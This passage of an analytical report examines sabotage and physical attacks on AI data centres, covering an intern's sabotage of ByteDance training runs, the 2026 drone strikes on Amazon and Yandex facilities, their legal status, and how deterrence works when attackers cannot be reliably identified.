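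Shared control over changes does not depend on guessing who is disloyal, but it slows work. If a second engineer had spent ten minutes checking each of the 9,582 changes for which ByteDance's staff stopped training jobs in three months, the checks would have taken about 1,600 hours, or the full-time work of roughly three people. ByteDance could easily afford that. Waiting for the second engineer would be a bigger problem, especially at night, and a busy colleague may approve a change without really reading it. The rule would make most sense for the largest training runs. Tian did his damage in exploratory research, where people try many ideas a day and the rule would slow work much more.

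Monitoring is useful only if somebody checks the results, and ByteDance had the records that identified Tian before anyone thought to look at them. Reading them routinely would have been less work than searching for months for defects that did not exist. But staff may resent routine checks, and researchers who suspect that any experiment could count against them may try fewer unusual ones.

Giving employees a way to raise concerns is probably the cheapest protection against an aggrieved insider. Tian says that his team told its leader about the other intern and got no help. He has an obvious interest in spreading the blame, but if his account is true, a manager could have saved the company months of trouble and a lawsuit by spending an hour on the complaint. Employees who are being threatened, or who fear what the project could become, might use the same channel. It will fail if people think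 that complaining makes them suspects, so a company that handles complaints and hunts for insiders through the same office may weaken both efforts.

### Whether such programmes work

In both the ByteDance and Google cases, investigators could use records to reconstruct what a named person had done, but the records did not stop that person in time. If the prosecutors' account is right, Google's controls did not prevent Ding from taking more than 500 files over a year.

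Known cases are a biased sample, however. An employee who considers sabotage but decides the risk is too great leaves no trace, and a company that stops an attempt early has little reason to announce it. American Security Project notes that data centres have no general duty to report intrusions, so the public cannot tell how common intrusions are. The same report cites industry surveys in which breaches by insiders are five times as frequent as those by outsiders. That ratio would be alarming if most of the insider breaches were deliberate, but they may include lost passwords and honest mistakes.

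In January 2026 NERC, the American electricity industry's reliability body, scored the insider threat to the power system at 3.75 for likelihood and 4.67 for impact, the highest in its assessment. AI data centres have no equivalent rating. NERC's scores are expert judgements about risk, so they don't show whether vetting or monitoring reduces it.

Companies could test themselves by staging harmless incidents without warning staff and measuring how long it takes someone to suspect interference. At ByteDance in 2024, this seems to have taken between ten days and four months, depending on whose account is right, and chance played a part.

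## Open strikes on data centres in the Gulf and Russia

In 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked data centres and made little effort to hide it, unlike the ByteDance intern, Stuxnet's sponsors and whoever hired the Starlink arsonists. These strikes are the best evidence so far of how long a modern data centre stays out of use after serious physical damage, although all of them happened during wars.

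### Iran's strikes on Amazon

On 1 March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck three data centres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Two were in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one was in Bahrain. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the sites went offline, and that people across the region lost access to banking, payment and delivery services and companies lost access to business software.

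The Intercept (2026) calls this the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history. Government data centres had come under attack before. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Ukrainian government data centres were among Russia's first cruise missile targets, according to *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) by the Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), a British charity.

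Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack on the Bahrain site was deliberate and meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The suspicion of military use had some basis, because the US military runs some of its computing on AWS, including Anthropic's AI model Claude for certain intelligence functions. AWS declined to comment on the claim, and nobody has publicly shown that these three sites did military work or that the strikes interrupted any.

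In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, Elisa Ewers of the Council on Foreign Relations says she thinks Iran attacks civilian infrastructure to show that fighting it directly will bring heavy losses. She thinks it chose these targets because technology investment is central to America's relationship with the Gulf states.

On 11 March a strike hit a data centre in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary data for Iran's army and its Revolutionary Guard Corps. Emily Harding reports in CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* that the strike disrupted military pay, but she does not say who carried it out. The same day, a news outlet affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 "tech targets" in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. The sites belonged to seven American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia.

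### From Kyiv to Yandex

In the war between Russia and Ukraine, Russia attacked data centres first. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, found that Russia had intensified its strikes on Ukrainian data centres and telecommunications since mid-September, according to NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure*. The institute thinks Russia was looking for other ways to defeat Ukraine after setbacks on the battlefield, and hoped to weaken Ukraine's economy.

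On 25 September Russian forces damaged a data centre in a Kyiv office building, killing at least three people and injuring seven, one of them a child. The data centre's owner, Datagroup, kept all its services running from backup sites. The next day Russian forces hit a data centre belonging to Cosmonova. It had to shut down, and several television channels went off the air, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* reports that about 100,000 households lost their internet connection. Hendrycks and his co-authors want AI companies to build data centres far from cities to avoid such casualties.

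Russia's Defence Ministry said it was striking data centres because they "process and transmit intelligence data" for Ukraine's armed forces. On 27 September it posted a picture of a drone on social media with the words "Digital detox" and "Mandatory!". According to Internetua, the ministry also confirmed attacks that day on data centres of the telecommunications companies Omega Telecom and Kyivstar, and called the data centres military targets because the companies provided internet and mobile connections to Ukrainian troops.

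Less than two weeks later, between 8 and 11 October, Ukrainian drones struck three of Yandex's six data centres. Yandex is Russia's largest technology company and runs a search engine, taxis, deliveries, payments and a cloud business. Kyiv called the strikes a response to the Russian attacks. Ukraine had been striking infrastructure important to Russian businesses for months, but Benson (2026) says in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* that this was the first time its campaign had included their data centres. The first strike injured nobody, according to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*.

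Two of the three sites stopped working entirely and the third lost part of its equipment. Russians could not order taxis, pay for things or read their email. The failures spread to banks, shops, news websites, St Petersburg's airport and a service that people with diabetes use to monitor their blood sugar, because they all relied on Yandex's computers. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) quotes a customer who kept all their money in a Yandex account and could not buy food. Yandex said the funds were safe but could not say when everything would work again. People in at least six other countries, from Serbia to Kyrgyzstan, also had trouble with its services.

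Yandex regularly practised shutting down one of its six data centres and moving the work to the other five, the BBC's Russian service found, but it then lost two and part of a third within four days. After the third strike, its cloud business went into what the company called emergency mode, and it advised customers to arrange backup capacity with its competitors. On the same day it changed its user agreement to disclaim liability for attacks by drones, missiles and other weapons, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia's internet into crisis*. If that clause holds, Yandex's customers will bear much of the loss, so a figure for the damage to Yandex alone would understate the cost of the strikes.

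### How long recovery took

Amazon's case has the longest public record. A cloud company divides each region into availability zones, groups of one or more data centres with their own power and network connections, so that a fault in one zone should not stop the others. A customer can keep its data in one zone or pay to store copies in several.

In March AWS reported structural damage, power disruption, and water damage from firefighting. On 15 September, 198 days after the strikes, it said it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" that customers had kept only in one of its three UAE zones. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the whole Bahrain region was effectively offline after damage to several zones. Early accounts mentioned only one damaged site in Bahrain, so either they understated the damage or later attacks added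 to it.

| Data centres | Date of strike | What stopped | Latest public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS in Bahrain | 1 March | The whole region | Still offline after 198 days; data kept only there is lost |
| AWS in the UAE, one zone | 1 March | The zone | Data kept only there is lost |
| AWS in the UAE, two other zones | 1 March | Some or all services | Data recovery unfinished after 198 days |
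| Datagroup in Kyiv | 25 September | Nothing, for customers | Services ran from backup sites |
| Yandex, three sites | 8 to 11 October | Two whole sites and part of a third | Repairs expected to take months |

The forecast for Yandex comes from Meduza and RFE/RL's *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business*. Two weeks after the first strike, Associated Press' *Ukraine's Strikes on Russian Data Centers Disrupt Key Services* (2026) still described key sites as knocked out.

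The security chief in the Gladstone report guessed that his data centre would need at least six months to recover, which now looks about right. The strikes don't confirm the $20,000 price, however, because a country at war sent these drones and hit several sites. Some of the 198 days may also reflect caution rather than repair time, so a peacetime repair could be faster. AWS has promised to replace the damaged equipment, but a company has little reason to hurry back into a building that may be struck again. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres would be targets if the fighting resumed.

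AWS said that most customers had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. More surprisingly, the rest permanently lost whatever they had kept only in the worst-hit zones. Markovic (2026) also reports the loss as permanent in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. An AI developer's saved copies of a training run are therefore little protection against the destruction of a building unless at least one is stored elsewhere.

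The Datagroup strike is the opposite case. It damaged a data centre, but customers noticed nothing. The state of the building alone therefore does not show how well an attack or a defence worked.

### The dispute over Yandex

Observers disagree about how much the Ukrainian strikes achieved. In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, the strategist Phillips O'Brien (2026) considers them very effective. He describes their strategic effects as instantaneous and takes Russian attempts to play down the damage as a sign that Moscow is worried. The last argument is weak, because Russia would also play down the damage if it were minor.

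O'Brien considers information warfare especially important, and one popular story after the strikes was that Russia's online propagandists had gone quiet. Cybersecurity experts said that Russian bot traffic had fallen to 49 per cent of its usual level, and President Zelensky said there was "less hatred and provocations" on social media. The Council on Foreign Relations and *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex data centers* (Markovic, 2026) both note that others soon disputed the connection. One reason for doubt is that "bot traffic" can mean any automated traffic. It may include the programs that Yandex's very large search engine uses to read websites, so it could fall by half even if the propagandists were unaffected.

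The effect on AI is also uncertain. The data centres that Ukraine struck house three Yandex supercomputers, which the company uses to train its AI models, among other things. On 12 October Meduza described their fate as unclear. The Associated Press wrote in a headline that the strikes "derail" AI research, which would be accurate if the machines burned or will stand idle for a long time. But a data centre that has stopped working may still contain working chips, which Yandex could move or leave in place until the power returns.

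In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Connor Martin thinks the strikes will probably set Russian AI back further, because the supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips that Russia cannot easily replace. Martin expects little effect on the global race, in which Russia was already behind the United States and China, by as much as three to five years according to a Kremlin-aligned university.

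An American developer that lost a few thousand A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, could replace them with better chips. Russia has poor access to advanced chips, so the ones it loses are hard to replace. This fits the earlier model of attacks on computing capacity, in which a country recovers fairly quickly from a single attack if it can keep adding chips, and much more slowly otherwise. If the Yandex strikes do hold Russian AI back for years, export controls will be part of the reason.

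After the strikes, Yandex said its top priority was keeping its services running and helping those affected. The modeller imagined that a country racing to superintelligence would instead put research ahead of customers. A government that believed it was close to superintelligence might overrule such a company, but it would have to explain to the public why research mattered more than their wages and medical devices.

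O'Brien and Martin don't really contradict each other, since one is writing about the war and the other about the AI race. The strikes greatly harmed daily life in Russia, and may have damaged an AI programme that was no threat to the leaders in that race.

### Whether anyone wanted to stop AI

None of the attackers said they wanted to stop an AI project. Iran cited military and intelligence support, Russia cited communications for Ukrainian troops, and Ukraine cited retaliation. The strike on the Bank Sepah site disrupted soldiers' pay. No government named a model that its rival should not train or offered to refrain from attacking if a project halted.

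This limits what the strikes can show about MAIM. They prove that states can wreck large data centres and will do so in wartime. They do not directly show whether a state at peace would take the same risk to prevent a rival's future advantage, or whether the rival would give way. But they have made such attacks seem less outrageous, so a threat to bomb an AI project is easier to believe than it was before 2026. Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that most governments would regard a missile strike on a data centre as unacceptable. O'Brien now expects governments to treat data centres as legitimate targets, and expects attacks on them in conflicts short of war as well.

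The strikes' effect on AI work in the Gulf is almost impossible to measure. The Amazon sites served ordinary cloud customers. The US military's use of Claude would be the most sensitive AI work the strikes might have interrupted, but Claude could also run on AWS computers in other countries.

### Stargate UAE and the price of insurance

Stargate UAE, a planned campus in Abu Dhabi, would be the largest AI facility outside the United States. Its planners at first imagined a site of ten square miles. Martin reports that Iran has explicitly threatened the project. In September Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the UAE was revising its plan after the Iranian attacks.

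If the revision leads to a smaller or later campus, Iran will have affected AI more by threatening an unfinished site than by striking three working ones, which would again fit the model. But the buyers of the chips intended for Abu Dhabi could install them in another country. The world's computing capacity would then fall only if suitable buildings and electricity were scarcer than chips.

Iran's threat also raises costs for companies that Iran never attacks. Joe Dominguez, who heads the American energy company Constellation, asked Axios who would insure a $20 billion facility in the Middle East that a $5,000 drone could take out. His comparison has the same flaw as the Gladstone ratio. Insurers need to calculate the expected annual loss, which is *pfV*, where *p* is the chance of an attack in a given year, *f* is the share of the site's value that an attack destroys and *V* is that value.

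If an attack would destroy half of a $20 billion site, a 2 per cent annual chance of one means an expected loss of $200 million a year, and a 10 per cent chance means $1 billion. A site that loses its value evenly over five years already costs its owner $4 billion a year in depreciation, so the risk of attack adds 5 per cent to that cost in the first case and 25 per cent in the second. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why investors might tolerate a small risk of attack and leave if it grew. Insurance premiums would be higher than the expected loss, because insurers want a profit and one war could damage many of their clients at once.

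Insuring sites in the Gulf has become more expensive, according to Martin. Harding suggests that the US government could act as a backup insurer if private policies do not pay out for acts of war. This would help companies stay in business, but it would move the loss to taxpayers without making an attack less likely, and might encourage companies to build in dangerous places.

Opinions differ on how long the damage to the Gulf's ambitions will last. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg, told Axios that the huge bet on the region as an AI hub looked in hindsight "like not a really great decision". Kahn wrote in March that the Gulf still had the cheap energy, money and location that had attracted technology companies. President Trump's visit in May 2025 brought investment pledges of more than $2 trillion, but these are easy to postpone.

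Amazon can afford the loss. It plans to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026, or about $600 million a day, so a $2 billion data centre equals just over three days of spending. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility* (2026) reports that customers had to move their work to other regions. The strikes seem more likely to change where companies build than how much they build.

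### When a data centre is a lawful target

International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, protects civilian buildings from attack, but a data centre that serves both civilians and an army can lose this protection. According to *Clouds of war* (2026), an analysis by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, the data centre must make "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying it, wholly or partly, must also offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

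UNIDIR considers the second condition the harder one to judge for digital infrastructure. It adds that the judgement must not depend on whether the operator has backups. An army therefore cannot make its data centre immune from attack by keeping copies of the data elsewhere.

An attacker that passes this test must still do what it can to check what it is attacking, and must not go ahead if it expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If the data centre belongs to a company like Yandex or Amazon, that harm could include failed payments and disrupted medical services far from the building, though lawyers disagree about how much of this indirect harm counts.

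The test leaves much unsettled in the 2026 cases. Iran could cite the American military's use of AWS, but UNIDIR found no public information showing that these particular sites contributed to military operations. If Fars was right that Iran struck them to identify their role, Iran had not established that role beforehand. Russia's stated reason, that Ukrainian data centres carry military data and communications, is a kind the law accepts, but the ministry would need evidence for each site. Kyiv said it struck Yandex in retaliation, which does not by itself turn a civilian building into a military one. Ukraine would have to show that Yandex's data centres helped the Russian army. For the Bank Sepah strike, the question is whether paying soldiers is close enough to fighting to count as a contribution to military action.

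States also have to protect the civilians under their own control. UNIDIR asks whether this duty might require them to keep military computing in separate data centres. Separation would make a bank's records safer, but armies rent commercial clouds because nobody else can provide computing on that scale. Mixing military and civilian computing can also spread a war, because data moves easily across borders. An army's computing may take place in a neutral country, and its enemy may be tempted to attack there.

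Engineers are civilians, and it is unlawful to attack them unless they take a direct part in hostilities. It is also unclear whether keeping a dual-use data centre running could count as direct participation.

None of these rules would permit a strike on an AI project in peacetime, because they only govern how states fight. The UN Charter governs whether a state may use force at all, and it generally allows force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. Hendrycks and Khoja describe sabotage under MAIM as self-defence, but training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, and few lawyers would defend a state that bombed a data centre to prevent a future danger. Even during a war, the possibility that a model might one day be decisive would be hard to count as a "definite" advantage.

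### Known attackers and continuing attacks

CEOBS cites a conservative NBC News estimate of 27 attacks on data centres by 17 October 2026. On 27 October, CEOBS wrote that there had been more since but gave no new total, so the safest count as of December is more than 27.

The attacks in the Gulf, Tehran, Kyiv and Russia described here add up to only 12 if we count each site once, including a data centre under construction for Russia's Sberbank that Ukraine struck in mid-October. If the CEOBS estimate covers all of these, more than half of the attacks it counts received much less attention. CEOBS gives no starting date for the total, and it is not obvious how to count two strikes on the same site or a strike on an office building that also contains a data centre. The total also does not measure severity, since the Datagroup strike and the loss of Amazon's Bahrain region would each count as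 one attack or a few.

The count does show that attacks continued although nobody had much doubt about who was responsible. Russia boasted of its strikes, and Ukraine explained its own. The attackers apparently did not think it worth having the anonymity that Stuxnet's sponsors had worked so hard to preserve.

The formula used for the Gladstone claim suggests why. In that example, the risk of exposure accounted for most of a covert attacker's expected cost of $45.08 million per success. Suppose instead that the attacker is at war with the victim and attacks openly. It is certain to be identified, but the victim is already bombing it and can add only $5 million of further punishment per attempt. With the other figures unchanged, the expected cost per success falls to $25.08 million. An open attack in wartime can therefore be cheaper than a covert one in peacetime, even before counting what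 the attacker saves by not having to hide.

Striking openly also lets an attacker explain its reasons. Ukraine could tell Russia that it was striking data centres because Russia had done so, which is close to the kind of warning that MAIM's escalation ladder is supposed to provide. It is unclear whether Russia heeded the warning. Ukraine went on to strike the Sberbank site within days, and the later attacks that CEOBS mentions do not show whether Russia became more careful.

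The threat of retaliation had not stopped Russia in September either, although Ukraine had been hitting Russian industry for months. Two countries that are already fighting have little left to threaten each other with. China and the United States would each have much to lose from openly striking the other's AI projects, so each would have a much stronger reason to hide a strike.

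## Deterring an attacker who may not be identified

A government that sabotages a rival's AI project in peacetime will probably try to hide its role, so the victim has to threaten an attacker it may never identify. The threat works if the chance of punishment multiplied by the harm it would do to the attacker is greater than what the attacker would gain. Suppose punishment would do the attacker 400 units of harm. If the sabotage is worth 100 units to the attacker, the chance of punishment has to be above 25 per cent, and if it is worth 300, the chance has to be above 75 per cent. If it is worth more than 400, even certain punishment will not deter the attacker.

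A state that expects its rival to gain permanent dominance might value sabotage enough to accept being identified and punished. Attribution is most useful against attackers with less at stake, such as a state that would like to slow a competitor but does not fear for its own survival. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't need attribution, but they are referring to the threat of sabotage that is meant to deter an AI project. A government that wants to deter the saboteurs has to know whom to punish.

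This simple condition leaves out the danger of punishing the wrong country. It also treats the chance of punishment as fixed, although that chance depends on how many other countries might have carried out the attack.

### Several suspects and unreliable evidence

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) adds both complications in a mathematical model of cyberattacks that also applies to other kinds of attack. The model has one victim and several potential attackers. At any time, at most one of them has an opportunity to attack, and it decides whether to do so. The victim then receives a "signal", which stands for all its evidence about whether an attack took place and who was responsible.

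The victim can misread the signal in three ways. A false alarm is when the victim sees an attack where there was none. In 2018 the US Democratic Party reported an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database, but its own Michigan branch had hired the hackers to simulate an attack. A detection failure is when the victim misses a real attack. While Stuxnet was damaging centrifuges at Natanz, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic saboteurs. Misidentification is when the victim blames the wrong attacker. According to American authorities, Russian security agencies that had stolen Democratic Party files posed as a lone Romanian hacker in 2016 to shift the blame.

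In the model, the victim wants to punish only the guilty party. Let *β* be the probability that a suspect is guilty, and *y* the benefit of retaliating, on a scale where the loss from hitting an innocent country is 1. Retaliation is worth *y* − (1 − *β*) on average, so the victim retaliates only if *β* is greater than 1 − *y*. If *y* is 0.3, the victim has to be more than 70 per cent sure that the suspect is guilty.

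A potential attacker compares what it would gain with how much attacking would raise its risk of punishment. A country that expects to be blamed for every mishap, whether or not it is responsible, has less to lose by attacking. Indiscriminate retaliation is therefore a poor deterrent, even for a government that does not care about fairness.

### An example with three suspects

Suppose someone has sabotaged an AI data centre, and investigators are certain that country A, B or C was responsible. They put the probabilities at 50, 30 and 20 per cent respectively, based on past behaviour and motives. They then find a clue that would appear after 70 per cent of attacks by B, but only 20 per cent of attacks by A or C.

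To update their suspicions, they multiply each country's initial probability by the chance that its attack would leave the clue. This gives 0.10 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.04 for C. They then divide each figure by the sum, 0.35, to get the new probabilities. The last two columns of the table show how the result would change if A behaved differently.

| Suspect | Before the clue | After the clue | If A attacked twice as often | If A often planted the clue |
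|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 50% | 29% | 44% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 60% | 47% | 42% |
| C | 20% | 11% | 9% | 8% |

B is now the main suspect, but there is a 40 per cent chance it is innocent. A victim that needs to be 70 per cent sure before retaliating does nothing. If B knows that investigators can never find more than this one clue, the threat of retaliation does not deter it.

A second clue, independent of the first and equally strong, would raise the probability for B to 84 per cent. The victim would then retaliate, with about a one in six chance of punishing an innocent country. Both clues would appear after 49 per cent of B's attacks, so a punishment of 400 would deter B from any sabotage worth less than 196. The second clue would add much less if both came from one informant, or from software that B had shared with A.

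A threat that deters B also makes the victim less sure that B is behind any given attack. If B attacked less than about 44 per cent as often as before, and A and C did not change, even two clues would leave the victim less than 70 per cent sure. B could then attack again without punishment. In the model's equilibrium, the victim's suspicions match how often each country actually attacks, and Baliga and colleagues prove that there is only one such equilibrium.

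### Hiding behind a more aggressive country

The fourth column of the table shows the model's main result. If A attacks twice as often, the probability that B is guilty given the same clue falls from 60 to 47 per cent, even though B's behaviour has not changed. B and C can both now attack more safely. In general, when one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, none of the others attacks less and some may attack more.

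A government can't deter its enemies one at a time when it may not be able to identify an attacker. The 2018 US National Defense Strategy proposed concentrating on China and Russia. Baliga and colleagues warn that smaller attackers would take advantage of this, and that their attacks would give China and Russia more cover.

If MAIM became accepted policy, several states would treat sabotage as a normal response to a rival's bid for dominance. Each would then be a plausible suspect in the others' attacks, which might make sabotage harder to deter.

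However, the model assumes that each attacker's gain is independent of what the others do, which fits AI badly. If Russia ruined an American AI project, China would benefit without taking any risk, so each might prefer to wait for the other to act. This would reduce the number of attacks, but nobody knows whether it would outweigh the effect of the extra cover.

An attacker can also imitate another country in what is called a false-flag operation. According to American officials, Russia's GRU tried to make its cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics look like North Korea's work. In the model, the most attractive countries to imitate are those that are aggressive, easy to imitate, and easy to detect and identify when they attack.

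In the last column of the table, for example, A can plant the clue well enough for it to appear after half of A's own attacks, so finding it leaves the probability that A was responsible at exactly 50 per cent. The possibility of imitation also helps B, which can say that A framed it. China is in a similar position to B, since its reputation gives others a reason to route attacks through it and makes its own denials more plausible.

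### When better detection backfires

Better detection usually helps. In the model, fewer false alarms always strengthen deterrence. Catching more attacks does too, provided that the victim can identify the newly detected attackers, or at least that its ability to identify attackers doesn't get worse. But the victim would be better off missing an attack than detecting it with evidence too weak to justify retaliation, because such evidence leads to no punishment and makes similar evidence against other suspects less convincing.

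Deterrence can suffer if the victim detects more attacks but confuses who carried them out. Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case in which Israel and Saudi Arabia may attack Iran, and Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first Iran misses a third of each country's attacks and correctly identifies the rest, except for a third of Saudi attacks, which it mistakes for Israeli ones. Israel attacks at 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 per cent. When an attack looks Israeli, Iran can therefore be 76 per cent sure that it is, just enough to retaliate.

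Iran then improves its detection so that it no longer misses any Israeli attacks, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. The result unfolds in three steps:

1. An attack that looks Saudi may now be Israeli, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia.
2. Saudi Arabia, no longer at risk, attacks at every opportunity. More of the attacks that look Israeli are now Saudi, and Iran's confidence in an Israeli-looking attack falls to about 62 per cent.
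3. Iran stops retaliating against Israel too, and Israel also attacks at every opportunity.

In this example, Iran suffers more attacks because it detects more of them. The numbers were chosen to produce this result, but the same effect can occur whenever a new detection system does not distinguish well between suspects.

Deterrence can also suffer when a victim looks for conclusive proof. Suppose the United States learns to recognise a feature that only North Korean attacks contain, but finds it in only a quarter of them. Evidence without the feature, which used to be enough to justify retaliation, now looks more like a false alarm. In the paper's numerical example, North Korea then attacks at a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter.

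Many faults in training large AI models have no clear cause. A monitoring system that reported more of these as possible sabotage, without identifying who was responsible, might weaken deterrence. Records that link a change to a particular employee, like those used to identify the ByteDance intern, are more useful, although they may not reveal a sponsor.

Developers should look for sabotage even if they cannot identify who did it. The model includes only the value of deterring and punishing attackers, but a developer who discovers that someone has corrupted a training run can also return to an earlier copy and save months of work.

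### What to threaten in advance

Once the damage is done, a victim often has less reason to retaliate than it had to threaten retaliation. It can partly solve this problem by committing to a policy in advance, for example through a military doctrine that commanders must follow. In the model, the best such policy leads every potential attacker to attack less often or equally often.

The best policy can involve retaliating more after strong evidence and less after weak evidence. In one of the paper's examples, a victim may receive either a weak or a strong clue. If it can't commit to a policy in advance, it retaliates half the time after either clue. Under the best commitment, it retaliates three-quarters of the time after the strong clue and never after the weak one. The stronger threat prevents many attacks, so a weak clue is more likely to be a false alarm. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach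 to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), by the same researchers, recommends aggressive retaliation when an attack's origin is clear and restraint when it is not.

This conflicts with a proposal by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, who wrote a 2010 book on cyberwar. They would hold governments responsible for any cyberattack that comes from their territory. A 1998 case shows the danger. The US Defense Department found intruders in its networks while preparing for possible military action in Iraq. The intrusions seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, investigators suspected Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

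In the model, adding a more destructive weapon to the victim's options always strengthens deterrence, while adding a milder one can weaken it. Suppose the attacker loses 100 from a heavy response and 20 from a light one. A victim that is only 75 per cent sure who attacked might use the heavy response if it had no alternative, but would prefer the light one because a mistake would do less harm. The attacker then expects to lose 20 instead of 100. However, the victim might also use the light response when it would otherwise have done nothing, so adding that option can either strengthen or weaken deterrence overall.

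The model is not enough to justify threatening war over a damaged data centre, because it ends after the victim retaliates, whereas a real attacker can strike back. Baliga and colleagues also acknowledge that it cannot account for every objection to threatening nuclear weapons, such as the danger of making their first use seem normal.

### The limits that secrecy sets

A government that has identified an attacker may be unable to prove the attacker's guilt in public. Its best evidence might be an intercepted conversation or a report from a spy, and publishing that evidence could prompt the attacker to change how it communicates or help it find the spy. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that states often want to reveal intelligence about other countries' violations but hold back for this reason.

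A victim can retaliate without convincing anyone else, but it must convince its allies if it wants them to impose sanctions too. Poland said it had "no doubt" about Russia's role in the Starlink fire, which left other governments to decide whether to trust its intelligence services. Allies with their own information may do so, but neutral countries have little reason to.

Carnegie and Carson think properly equipped international organisations can ease this problem by analysing and acting on sensitive intelligence that states share with them. Their examples concern nuclear weapons. A similar body for AI would have to keep secrets from the states it investigated, some of which might be members. It would also need engineers who could tell sabotage from an ordinary failed training run.

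Threats of cyberattack are also hard to make credible because they depend on secrecy. A state can display missiles in a parade without making them less useful, but it can't show that it has secret access to a rival's computers without prompting the rival to look for that access and close it. This problem affects both a state that threatens an AI project under MAIM and a victim that threatens a cyberattack in return. The other side may not believe a vague threat, but a specific one may stop working once it is made.

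States can avoid part of this problem by demonstrating a secret capability against someone else, or by using one they were about to lose anyway. They can also rely on visible punishments such as sanctions and military force. In 2019 Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers, apparently the first direct military response by a state to a cyber threat. An enemy could see that military capability without learning anything about how Israel had found the hackers.

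A state's ability to identify attackers can deter them only if they have some knowledge of it. In 2012 Leon Panetta, then US Defense Secretary, warned potential aggressors that the United States had "the capacity to locate them". He could say this without explaining how it would do so. Governments can also build this reputation by regularly making accusations that later prove correct, though each accusation may reveal a little about their methods.

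Nobody can hide a campus that uses more electricity than San Diego, so a saboteur will know where it is. But outsiders may not know whether its chips are training a dangerous model, answering customers' questions or sitting idle. An attacker may therefore damage the data centre without affecting the project it wanted to stop.

After an attack, the victim cannot hide a burning building, but it may be able to keep the attacker from learning whether it lost a training run. If the sabotage itself was also hidden, the public may never learn about it, which would leave the government free to choose its response without pressure to act.

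### Whether large attacks stay anonymous

The difficulty of attribution is easy to exaggerate. Rid and Buchanan argue that the quality of an attribution depends on the skill, time and political attention a government gives it. If so, the largest attacks should be the easiest to trace, because governments will devote the most effort to them. Large attacks also need more people and preparation, which leave more evidence, and few states have both the ability and a motive to carry them out.

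Many of the cases fit this view. Outsiders suspected the United States and Israel soon after Stuxnet came to light, and they still do. Specialists agreed that Russia had attacked Poland's energy system but disagreed about which Russian service was responsible. The mistaken suspicion of Iraq in 1998 ended when American investigators eventually found the teenagers. By contrast, the Metcalf shooting and the Berlin arson attacks have not led to convictions. They seem to have needed few people, and the suspects in Berlin are domestic extremists.

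A list of known attacks leaves out those that nobody recognised. Fast16 went unidentified for two decades, and its sponsor is still uncertain. Secretly degrading an AI model would be the same kind of attack.

Attribution that takes two years may still deter a state that expects to face the same rivals for decades, but it would do little to deter one that needs to delay a rival by only a few months to win an AI race and expects to be too powerful to punish afterwards.

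Eventual attribution therefore seems most likely after visible, large-scale destruction in peacetime. A state that blew up an American AI campus would have to assume that US intelligence would spend years trying to identify it and would probably succeed. If the state instead used an insider to make a model slightly worse, it could reasonably hope that the developer would never investigate.

### Knowing and staying silent

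A government that knows who attacked it may prefer not to name the attacker publicly. A public accusation creates pressure to retaliate, and retaliation could start a conflict far more damaging than the original attack. The attacker may also find it easier to stop if nobody has humiliated it in public.

Accusations can also weaken the rules they are meant to defend. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicising violations reveals how common they are, which can make other states less willing to comply. It also makes the violations seem more threatening to those states. Using evidence from efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, they find that enforcers who understand these dangers publicise violations selectively. A government that announced every attempt to sabotage its AI projects might persuade other countries that such sabotage was widespread.

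When a government does not name its attacker, outsiders cannot tell whether it does not know who attacked it or has decided not to say, so attribution looks harder than it is. In the early 2000s, in a series of intrusions known as Titan Rain, hackers stole Army helicopter specifications, Air Force flight-planning software and plans for a NASA Mars orbiter from American military networks. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* explains that the United States did not retaliate because attribution was difficult. Investigators had traced the intrusions to computers in China, and the government may well have held back for fear that someone else had used those computers. But it may also have been fairly sure who was responsible and wanted to avoid a quarrel, or been reluctant to punish a kind of spying that it practises itself.

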